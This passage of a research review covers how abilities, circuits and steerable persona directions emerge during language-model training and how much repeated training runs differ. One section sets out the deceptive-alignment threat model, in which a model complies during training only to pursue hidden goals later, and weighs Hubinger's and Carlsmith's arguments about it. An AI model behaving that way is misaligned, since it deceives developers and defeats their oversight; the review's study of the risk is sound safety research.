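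In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than the tasks it combined. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. Ties counted as the expected order, and they occur easily when checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. The three strongest exceptions all involved giving a first letter, possibly because the simple version of this task used whole sentences while the composites needed the first letter of a single word. The simple task may therefore have been harder than the matching step in the composite. People defined the dependencies when they designed the tasks, and a model may not solve a composite by combining the same parts. This was apparently the case in some of Minniti and colleagues' small networks.

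### Predicting a learning curve from internal activity

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that a model handles in similar ways internally have similar learning curves. For each task, they took prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged its internal activity at the last position. This average is called a function vector. They then held out one composite task at a time, 26 in all, and predicted its accuracy at each training step $t$ from the other tasks' accuracies at the same step:

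$$\hat{a}(t) = k^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\, y_t$$

Here $y_t$ lists the other tasks' accuracies, $k$ holds the similarities between the held-out task's function vector and theirs, and $K$ holds the similarities among the other tasks. Each prediction is in effect a weighted mixture of the other tasks' learning curves. The identity matrix $I$, multiplied by a small constant $\lambda$, keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

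The average $R^2$ was between .68 and .84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, $R^2$ was .99 for translating French into English capitals but only .51 for translating English into French capitals. The $R^2$ in this study is a squared correlation, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. This explains why $R^2$ fell only moderately, and even rose in two models, when composites were predicted from simple tasks alone, although the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. Simple tasks seem to be more useful for predicting when a model will improve at a composite than how good it will become at it.

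The method can estimate a learning curve that nobody measured, but it can't forecast one. It requires the other tasks' accuracies at the same training step and a model that can already do the held-out task at least some of the time, because the function vector comes from correct answers. Developers therefore couldn't use it to anticipate an ability their model has never shown.

### A stable algorithm with changing heads

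Abilities can appear in a regular order even if the circuits behind them change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they automatically scored every connection between components and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

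They studied one task in most detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". By the end of training, Pythia-160M did this in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Another group, called S-inhibition heads, uses this information to direct later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

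Larger Pythia models also used duplicate-token heads in the first step, which attend from a token to its own earlier occurrence.

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the improvement on the task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. The two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, learned the task at a pace closer to the 160-million-parameter model's than to the medium-sized models'.

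Individual heads kept changing after the circuit formed. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover by about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in sequences such as days of the week, lost that role late in training just as another head took it up. The model's performance stayed roughly level throughout.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads by measuring how much of each step the expected heads performed. They ablated the heads of the expected type and divided the damage by the damage from ablating every head that could have supplied the next step. These shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed, even when heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

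This is direct evidence of a stable algorithm because it comes from ablation at many checkpoints. However, a share of 50% leaves plenty of room for other mechanisms, and the researchers measured only the steps they had found in the finished model. They also chose tasks that small models can solve, and warn that harder tasks might allow several algorithms.

### Induction heads and attention sinks

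*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters for each token. Xu tested up to ten checkpoints of each model on sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears and A later appears again. An attention head's induction selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its average attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head if this ratio was at least 50.

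The study also followed attention sinks, a second pattern that is easy to confuse with the formation of useful circuits. In this pattern, many heads in trained language models put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute must still put its attention somewhere, and it may use the first token for this. The table gives the first sampled checkpoint, in billions of tokens, at which each model passed a milestone.

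| Milestone | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu concludes that induction formed 10 to 20 times earlier than attention sinks in OLMo and OLMoE, measured in tokens and using the 50% milestone. With the 10% milestone, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of two, and Pythia passed both milestones at the same checkpoint. OLMoE's induction heads could have formed well before its first checkpoint, which would widen its gap again. The evidence for two separate events is strongest in OLMo, where the share of sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two sampled checkpoints, long after induction had appeared. Those checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, about 5% of the run, so the rise could have been sudden or fairly steady.

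The timing matters to researchers who look for new mechanisms by searching for large internal changes. In OLMo, the largest change in attention patterns was the spread of attention sinks, which don't carry out the task. Someone who looked only for the largest change would have found the sinks and missed the much smaller group of induction heads.

### Heads that leave the circuit

Xu then compared the heads that first passed the induction threshold with those that passed it at the end of training. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. These values are coarse because the groups contained only a handful of heads, and different changes during training can produce similar values. In OLMo, the overlap was a third because the one early head still passed at the end, along with two new heads.

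In the other two models, some heads did stop acting as induction heads. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the two strongest early induction heads fell from above 150 to 3 or less by the end of training, while another head's rose from 25 to 165. Once a head had become a sink, however, it remained one at every later checkpoint Xu examined.

A head can stop showing the induction pattern and still contribute to the task, so Xu also used ablation. When the circuits first formed, removing the heads that would later lose this pattern lowered accuracy on the synthetic task by about 10 percentage points in both Pythia and OLMoE. By the end of training, removing the same heads did not lower accuracy in Pythia, where all of them had become sinks, but still lowered it by 4 points in OLMoE. One OLMoE head had become a sink and no longer mattered. Another had become a duplicate-token head, and removing it alone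 lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss given that final accuracy on this difficult test was 4–5%. Removing random heads from the same layers typically did much less damage.

OLMoE also relied on a head that never passed the induction threshold. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint, and removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points. The standard two-head induction circuit has no separate step for finding duplicates, so OLMoE seems to rely on more than that circuit. Only OLMoE had heads that switched from induction to duplicate detection, so it is unclear how common this switch is.

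Tigges and colleagues' finding that the algorithm stays stable is compatible with Xu's finding that the heads change. Tigges and colleagues selected the relevant heads anew at every checkpoint based on what each head did, so one head could replace another in a role without affecting their measure of the algorithm, and they observed such replacements. They also found that circuits in larger models tended to keep more of the same components, but Xu still found substantial turnover at around a billion parameters.

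Anyone who wants to find a circuit early and track it therefore has to follow the function and search for the heads again at each checkpoint. An early search is still useful. Two of OLMo's three final induction heads had already passed the threshold at 10 billion tokens, 0.3% of the way through training. But in Pythia and OLMoE, an early list would also have included strong heads that later left, and disabling the heads on that list would not have stopped others from taking over the role. Researchers can find the heads again at each checkpoint because they have a precise test for induction. For a mechanism without such a test, they would have to rely on the identity of its components, which changes during training. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) reports similar turnover among single neurons. Many neurons that respond to a particular context, such as German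 text, form together early in training, and the model later unlearns most of them.

Xu also looked for an internal sign that appears before the attention pattern does. The participation ratio measures roughly how many independent directions a head's output varies in:

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction $i$. If the output is spread equally over ten directions, PR is 10. In Pythia-1B's strongest induction head, PR rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, while the head's induction selectivity was still below 4 at 1.1 billion. All ten final induction heads that Xu examined showed a raised PR at or before the checkpoint where they passed the threshold. However, PR also rises in sinks and in heads with other roles. It can suggest that a head is specializing, but not what the head will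 do.

### Dating the induction circuit in OLMo

Xu's date of 23 billion tokens for OLMo's induction circuit is about 30 times what Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts, but the two dates mark different events. The formula predicts when the best head's prefix-matching score starts to rise, whereas Xu's date is the first sampled checkpoint where three heads have passed a demanding threshold. OLMo 1B processed about 2 million tokens per step, for which the formula gives a date of 0.7 to 0.8 billion tokens, depending on how the batch is divided into sequences. All dates in the table are in billions of tokens.

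| Event | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Best head's score starts to rise (formula) | 0.8 | 0.7–0.8 |
| First head reaches a selectivity of 50 | 0.5–2.1 | 2–10 |
| Three heads reach a selectivity of 50 | 6 | 23 |

The middle row contains ranges because Xu's results disagree. In a count of how many final heads had passed the threshold, the first appears at 0.5 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 billion in OLMo. A separate screen of all heads found none before 6 billion in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo. The screen's Pythia date is too late, because it skipped the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where another of Xu's measurements found a head with a selectivity of 125.

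In Pythia, the choice of threshold and checkpoints can explain the whole difference between 0.8 and 6 billion tokens. In OLMo, counting the first head instead of the third reduces the gap from a factor of 30 to between 3 and 13. The rest may be impossible to explain, since OLMo has no checkpoint before 2 billion tokens. If the first head didn't form until 10 billion tokens, the formula probably doesn't fit OLMo, which Aoyama and colleagues didn't use to derive it. The conflict therefore comes mostly from differing definitions, but the available checkpoints can't rule out a real difference between the models.

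### When steering starts to work

Some behaviors that matter for safety, such as flattering users, have no known circuit. Researchers can still study them through directions in a model's internal activity. They record the activity on text that shows a trait and text that shows its opposite, then use the difference as a vector. Activation steering adds or subtracts this vector while the model writes, which can strengthen or weaken the trait. If it does, the direction affects the behavior, but this doesn't reveal the mechanism behind the trait.

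In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested steering throughout the training of Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned each checkpoint lightly on dialogue so that it could follow instructions. Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger when prompted, so they concluded that steerability is a separate property that develops later. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and still gave inconclusive results at the end of training.

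*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) found nearly the opposite in OLMo-3, another 7-billion-parameter model. The study extracted vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), impolite and humorous. The first vectors worked within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have existed even sooner, but the method needs coherent text that shows the trait, which earlier checkpoints could not write. The traits again differed in timing. Steering toward evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humor still barely worked at the end of pretraining. Steering could also be strong at checkpoints that rarely expressed the trait when prompted, the reverse of the order in Crystal.

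The two studies used different models, traits and extraction methods, but the size of the added vector may be especially important. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled it to the model's own activity:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the activity at one layer, $v$ is the trait vector, $\mu$ is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and $c$ is a constant. They did this because activity changes considerably in size over pretraining. She and colleagues used the same scaling factor at every checkpoint, so the addition could have been far larger relative to the model's activity at some checkpoints than at others. It wasn't simply too weak to matter early on, because steering the early checkpoints lowered their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But it could have been the wrong size to produce a coherent angry reply. Their date of 68% may therefore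 say more about the method than about Crystal, and repeating the test with scaled vectors would settle this.

Vectors from OLMo-3's early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as evidence that the same direction persists through all later training, but the vectors' geometry only partly supports this. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so 0.3 shows a real relationship, but the vectors are far from identical. When the researchers extracted the evil vector from a single checkpoint using three styles of prompt, the results had pairwise similarities below 0.5, yet all three worked. Many directions can apparently produce the same trait, so an early vector could still work even if the model had since reorganized how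 it represents that trait.

Results were also mixed for Apertus, the second model in the study. Most of its early vectors still worked on the chat version, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion of about 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect. For at least one safety-relevant trait, a direction found early in pretraining may therefore be of little use for controlling the finished model.

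### What checkpoints alone cannot settle

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that pretraining is the natural time to intervene on these directions because they form early and persist, but that doesn't follow from their observations. A trait that forms early might be easier to prevent at that stage, or it might form again from the remaining data after any early change. Late training could also be enough to suppress it. In OLMo-3, steering toward evil and sycophancy became less effective after training on preferences between responses, one of the last stages. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would have to change the training at different times and compare the finished models.

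Order alone doesn't establish that one ability or circuit depends on another. Name-mover heads form at about the time a model learns to choose the right name, and ablation shows that the model uses them. But ablating a head at one checkpoint only shows whether the model relies on it at that point, not whether the ability would have developed another way if the head had never formed. Similarly, a model that learns a composite task after its parts might have learned the task without learning the parts first. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* describes parts of a circuit that formed independently. One neuron came to respond to German text, and others came to continue common German phrases. They later gradually combined into a circuit in which the first neuron activates the others.

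Events can also coincide because of the training schedule. The same paper found that many tasks improved abruptly at the same time as the learning-rate warmup, the initial period in which the size of the weight updates gradually increases. Models in one family usually share a schedule and training data, so similar timing across model sizes is weaker evidence of a general rule than it appears. Agreement between families, as in Liu and colleagues' study, is stronger evidence, although those families also use broadly similar text and training methods.

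Finally, each of Xu's three models comes from a single run with a single seed. Turnover occurred in some form in all three, but retraining the same model could change which heads leave, which ones replace them and when.

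## What differs between repeated training runs

If training is canalized, another seed or a small disturbance should produce much the same model. Repeated runs usually agree closely in their loss, their average accuracy, and the order in which they acquire abilities. How closely they agree in the algorithms they use and their behavior on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs seems to depend on whether the training data allow more than one good solution.

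### Average accuracy and individual answers

Small image classifiers train quickly, so researchers can repeat a run thousands of times. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the seed. On average the networks labeled 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart. Most of that gap was luck, since the quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

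To estimate how much the networks really differed in quality, Jordan compared them with coin flips. Suppose that each network's result on each image is an independent flip of a biased coin, with the bias set by how many networks get that image wrong. Error rates would then vary between runs by a predictable amount, and any further variation would reflect real differences. The estimate of that real variance is

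$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{err}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of test images, $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that get image $i$ wrong, and $\mathrm{Var}(\text{err})$ is the observed variance in error rate. Coin flips alone predict a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed value was 0.149, which leaves a real standard deviation of only about 0.033 points. By this measure, training is strongly canalized.

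Some training setups are much less stable. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each on a small classification task. The estimated real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

Even the stable CIFAR-10 networks disagreed about individual images. After 128 epochs of training, two networks with different seeds gave different answers on 5.19% of the test images. Jordan looked for the cause by separating three sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the data, and the random flips and shifts applied to training images. Varying one source alone produced less variation than varying all three in short training runs, but about as much in 64-epoch runs. Across 4,000 runs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when all three sources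 varied.

Repeating a 2021 experiment by Summers and Dinneen, Jordan tested an even smaller change by training pairs of networks from the same seed but multiplying a single weight in one of them by 1.001. When Jordan made this change at the start of a 128-epoch run, the networks ended up disagreeing on 5.14% of images, almost as many as networks with different seeds. Earlier changes caused more disagreement.

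In biology, canalization means that small disturbances fade. Here, a tiny disturbance didn't change average accuracy but changed hundreds of individual answers. Anyone who intervenes midway through a run therefore needs a control run with a trivial disturbance. Otherwise, they may attribute differences to their intervention that any small change would have caused. The effect of timing may arise simply because a later change leaves fewer training steps for differences to grow.

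### When a run's outcome becomes fixed

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a test that can rule out that explanation. Their method, instability analysis, finds the point in training after which random noise no longer changes which region of the loss landscape a network ends up in:

1. Train a network for $k$ steps and make two copies.
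2. Train both copies to the end, with different data orders and different random changes to the images.
3. Draw a straight line between the two sets of final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and measure the error of the networks along it.

The instability is the height of the barrier on that line:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\bigl(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\bigr) - \frac{E(W_1) + E(W_2)}{2}$$

where $E$ is the error rate. If the barrier is below two percentage points, Frankle and colleagues call the network stable. In most of their networks, copies made at the very start ended up separated by a barrier so high that networks near its peak did no better than random guessing. But every network became stable well before the end of training.

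| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These dates use error on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any point they checked.

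Copies made later also have less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the two CIFAR-10 experiments, training every copy for the full number of steps after the split and restarting its learning-rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from before. The state the network has reached by the split therefore keeps the copies from drifting apart, rather than a shortage of remaining steps or smaller updates.

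This resembles a ball passing a fork in Waddington's landscape. Before the fork, noise can send two copies into different valleys, and afterward it only moves them around within one. The test is a limited guide to circuits. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes a network's weights but not its behavior, so a barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they work differently. Networks with no barrier between them may also use different circuits. The disturbances were ordinary training noise, so a run that is stable in this sense might still respond to a deliberate change in its data.

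Frankle and colleagues also looked for small subnetworks that could reach full accuracy by themselves. They trained a network to the end, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their values at step $k$ and trained again. The sparsest subnetworks matched the full network only if they were stable to noise, which in larger networks required resetting the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. So such a subnetwork can exist early in training, but this procedure uses the finished network to decide which weights belong to it.

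### Fifty runs of a language model

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, brought seed studies to language model pretraining. They took five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and added nine new runs of each to the original one. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs. The general course of training was also consistent. At every model size, accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens), close to when earlier studies had seen induction heads and several other circuits appear. The models began to learn gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a female noun, between steps 100 and 1,000. The researchers also summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and used a statistical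 model to divide each run into five states. The 160-million-parameter runs changed state at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 1,600 steps.

This fits the similar ordering of abilities across model families, but it is less direct evidence about order because the five states describe weights rather than abilities. The study also didn't rank individual tasks or follow a circuit in each seed. All the runs shared a learning-rate schedule, and changes in the models' internal representations peaked around step 2,000, when the warmup ended, so some of the regular timing may come from the schedule.

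Individual answers varied much more than the averages. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches due to chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If four options are equally popular, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option on 62.5% of questions. Agreement had been higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, possibly because all the models were still giving the same wrong default answers. The runs thus became less alike in their answers as they became more accurate.

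The two exceptional runs show how hard it can be to use such differences for early warning. Both had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their weight statistics left the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell, and a regression on the full sequence identified them as underperformers. But the researchers had only two such runs to learn from, and when they used only the earlier part of the sequence, they could not predict final performance reliably until at least step 120,000 of 143,000.

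### The same test score with different syntax

Training runs can differ far more on questions unlike the training data than on ordinary test questions, which resemble it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier. On the standard MNLI test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of answers.

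They then tested the models on sentences designed to make shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This usually works on the training data, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories and varied this much only in the one where word overlap gives the wrong answer.

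*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that later researchers found essentially the same two groups whether they sorted the 100 models by success on the overlap examples or by which low-loss region they occupied. One group made some use of syntax, while the other treated sentences almost as unordered collections of words. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining did not determine which strategy a fine-tuned model would use.

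Unfamiliar tests do not always reveal such a split. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on several other collections. The estimated real standard deviation between models was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 on sketches, which is more than seven times as large but still small. The BERT models varied more on the overlap examples because two quite different strategies worked almost equally well on their training data.

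### Two rules for parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, constructed a task where that ambiguity is exact. A transformer reads a sequence of parentheses and answers "true" or "false". Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a sequence of length $n$. The training examples fit two rules:

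- **Equal counts:** answer "true" if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- **Proper nesting:** answer "true" if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers kept the sequences on which the rules disagree for the OOD test.

| Sequence | Equal counts | Proper nesting | Where it appears |
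|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | true | true | Training |
| `((()` | false | false | Training |
| `())(` | true | false | OOD test only |

Under the nesting rule, the correct answer on the OOD test is always "false", so a model that follows nesting scores 100% and one that follows equal counts scores 0%. Neither score is better in itself, because the training data don't favor either rule.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied weight decay across three strengths. For each of the 18 combinations, they used five sets of initial weights and three data orders. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences.

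Changing only the initial weights or only the data order often shifted a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by more than 10 points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. Neither had a noticeably larger effect. Wang and Murfet repeated the experiment with a single three-layer design, combining ten seeds with ten data orders. Most of their 100 models followed the equal-count rule and some followed the nesting rule, with an average OOD accuracy of 31%. Changing the training data could also shift this split.

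With the same training data, how much the learned rule varied between seeds depended on architecture and weight decay. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule. Two-layer models mostly leaned toward the nesting rule, and only 2% of them scored below 20% on the OOD test. Three-layer models varied most, with 20 of the 90 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring at least 90%. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and all of those that learned the task scored above 60%.

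Li and colleagues conclude that models follow rules categorically rather than by degrees, which describes the clearest cases, but many of their 270 models fell in between. Only three rejected every OOD sequence, and only 53% settled into consistently low or consistently high OOD accuracy by the end of training. The conclusion gets more support from a second experiment, on 79 language models that had learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. On sentences where the rules differ, these models also separated into two groups.

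Of the 30 one-layer parentheses models trained without weight decay, 18 judged OOD sequences by a rule that nobody had built into the task, answering "true" whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar sequences, where it would have failed on half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar inputs but not on others. Many one-layer models that ended up following equal counts had passed through a stage with the same OOD accuracy. At the few saved checkpoints where the researchers could check individual answers, models with that accuracy nearly always went by the first symbol. If the explanation is right, a mechanism from early training can remain in a model unnoticed and determine its answers on unfamiliar inputs, and researchers who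 had tracked the run would know to test for it.

### Different circuits behind the same rule

Models that follow the same rule can still work differently inside. Networks that learned modular addition from different seeds used the same algorithm with different frequencies. Induction heads also form in different positions from one language model to another, although the four seeds in *Embryology of a Language Model* had a similar overall organization. In those cases only the details of the algorithm varied, whereas the parentheses models varied more.

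Li and colleagues examined where each head directs its attention at the end of a sequence. Some heads distinguished positions where nesting had already failed, meaning more parentheses had closed than opened, from the other positions. The two main types were violation-detecting heads, which always attended more to the failures, and sign-matching heads, which attended more to the failures if the sequence ended in one and otherwise to the other positions. Among models with at least one such head, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both. The models also differed in depth and weight decay, so chance isn't the only reason for this variety.

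Whether a model showed either type of head on familiar sequences predicted how it would treat unfamiliar (OOD) ones. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most OOD sequences, as the nesting rule requires. Of the models that rejected most OOD sequences, 32% had neither type of head and evidently used some other mechanism. Two-layer models tend to follow the nesting rule anyway, which makes the 96% less impressive, but the association also held within each depth.

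Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. This lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help carry out the rule. Surprisingly, it raised OOD accuracy in models with sign-matching heads, so those heads had been counteracting the rule that their presence predicted the model would follow. Accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6 points on average, and the size of that drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the change in OOD accuracy. An ablation tested on ordinary inputs can therefore make a component look unimportant when it has a large effect on unusual ones, and two runs could pass the same ablation tests yet contain different mechanisms.

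### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical failure in which a model behaves well during training in order to get through it, and plans to pursue other goals later. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that this is the default outcome of machine learning. By assumption, a deceptive model and a truly aligned one behave identically during training, just as the two parentheses rules do. Which one training produces then depends on its inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

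Because researchers understand these biases poorly, Hubinger makes the argument twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models. Judging whether a run will produce a deceptive model then requires estimating how many successive changes that would take and how much each would improve performance, since gradient descent favors steep improvements. If path dependence is low, runs converge on the same simple solution regardless of what happened early on, so one only has to ask which kind of model is simplest.

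Hubinger compares three kinds of model under both high and low path dependence. All three fully understand what their developers want. The first has the developers' own goals built in, the second is motivated to find out what the developers want and do it, and the third complies only to get through training. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both plausible, and treated them as ends of a continuum.

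In the parentheses experiments, one-layer models with weight decay always learned the same rule, whereas the rule that three-layer models learned from the same data depended heavily on the random seed. These results support treating high and low path dependence as separate cases, and suggest that machine learning as a whole doesn't belong to either. Commenters on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a companion essay, also said that path dependence probably varies between training processes. If so, developers could try to choose how much of it they get.

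Hubinger cites two results as evidence for low path dependence, but both are weaker evidence than they seem for predicting what a particular training run will learn. The first is grokking, where networks eventually converge on an exact algorithm. In modular addition, weight decay favors the general solution over memorization by penalizing large weights, but there may be no similar pressure for or against deceptive alignment. The second is Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent reaches each function about as often as Bayesian statistics predicts. Most of that probability was spread over a few tens of functions, so even someone who knew the exact odds could not predict which function the next run would find.

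The evidence for high path dependence has gaps too. McCoy and colleagues' BERT results, which Hubinger cites, show that fine-tuning runs can diverge, but not when a run's strategy becomes fixed. The companion essay separates that question from several others, including how much final models vary, whether they form distinct clusters, whether a half-trained model can be used to predict the finished one, and whether early circuits survive. The essay suggests that these properties occur together but acknowledges that this is unproven.

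In the experiments so far, the properties often don't occur together. Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers varied at first but became committed early. Parentheses models that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the familiar sequences, so an early OOD test would have given a misleading result. The essay predicts that high path dependence will help with safety, because traits found midway through training should persist and early interventions should last. That holds only if runs commit early. A trait that varies between seeds and settles late would be hard to predict from other runs and hard to catch in time.

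Carlsmith notes in the report *Scheming AIs* that arguments about the path training takes may be irrelevant if training in effect compares the different kinds of model directly and favors one of them. Hubinger's low-path-dependence analysis would then apply.

Seed studies can't settle how often training would produce a deceptive model, because none of these models had goals to hide. They show that one well-behaved run is poor evidence that the next will behave well. Suppose one seed in ten leads to a harmful rule that standard tests miss. A developer who trained ten models and tested them perfectly would still have a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of finding no harmful ones. For the largest models, developers can rarely afford even ten runs.

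### Where the comparison with embryos misleads

Natural selection shaped the buffering in embryos, so biologists can expect it to protect traits that matter for survival. Gradient descent corrects a disturbance only if it raises the training loss. If a parentheses model drifts from checking nesting toward checking for equal counts, and its loss on the training examples stays the same, gradient descent won't correct the drift. Calling training "canalized" because every run reaches the same loss may therefore wrongly suggest that out-of-distribution behavior is also protected.

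The closest thing to selection is developers keeping the settings that work best. Jordan's experiments suggest how this could make runs more alike. Of 13 learning rates, the one with the highest average accuracy also had the lowest variance between runs, and doubling that rate raised the estimated real variance about fivefold. Developers who tune for accuracy may therefore also select for consistent accuracy, but not for consistent behavior on inputs they never test.

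A better parallel with the biology is that extreme conditions can expose an organism's hidden variation, just as McCoy and colleagues' reversed sentences exposed differences between runs that the standard test had missed. But Waddington heated flies while they were still developing, whereas an OOD test changes only the inputs to a finished model. Such a test can therefore reveal that two runs diverged without showing when.

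## Timed disruptions of training and the search for critical periods

Researchers can disturb training at different times and compare the finished networks to find out when a run's outcome becomes fixed. Small image classifiers show critical periods under ordinary training settings, but much of the damage from these disruptions depends on those settings. The evidence from language models is mixed.

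### Blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, modeled their experiment on infant cataracts, which can permanently weaken a child's sight if surgeons remove them too late. They trained networks to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a set number of epochs, they restored the sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs, so every network received the same amount of normal training at the end.

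Networks trained on blurred images recovered if the blur was removed early in training. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, and in the worst cases the error rate was three times that of a network trained only on sharp images.

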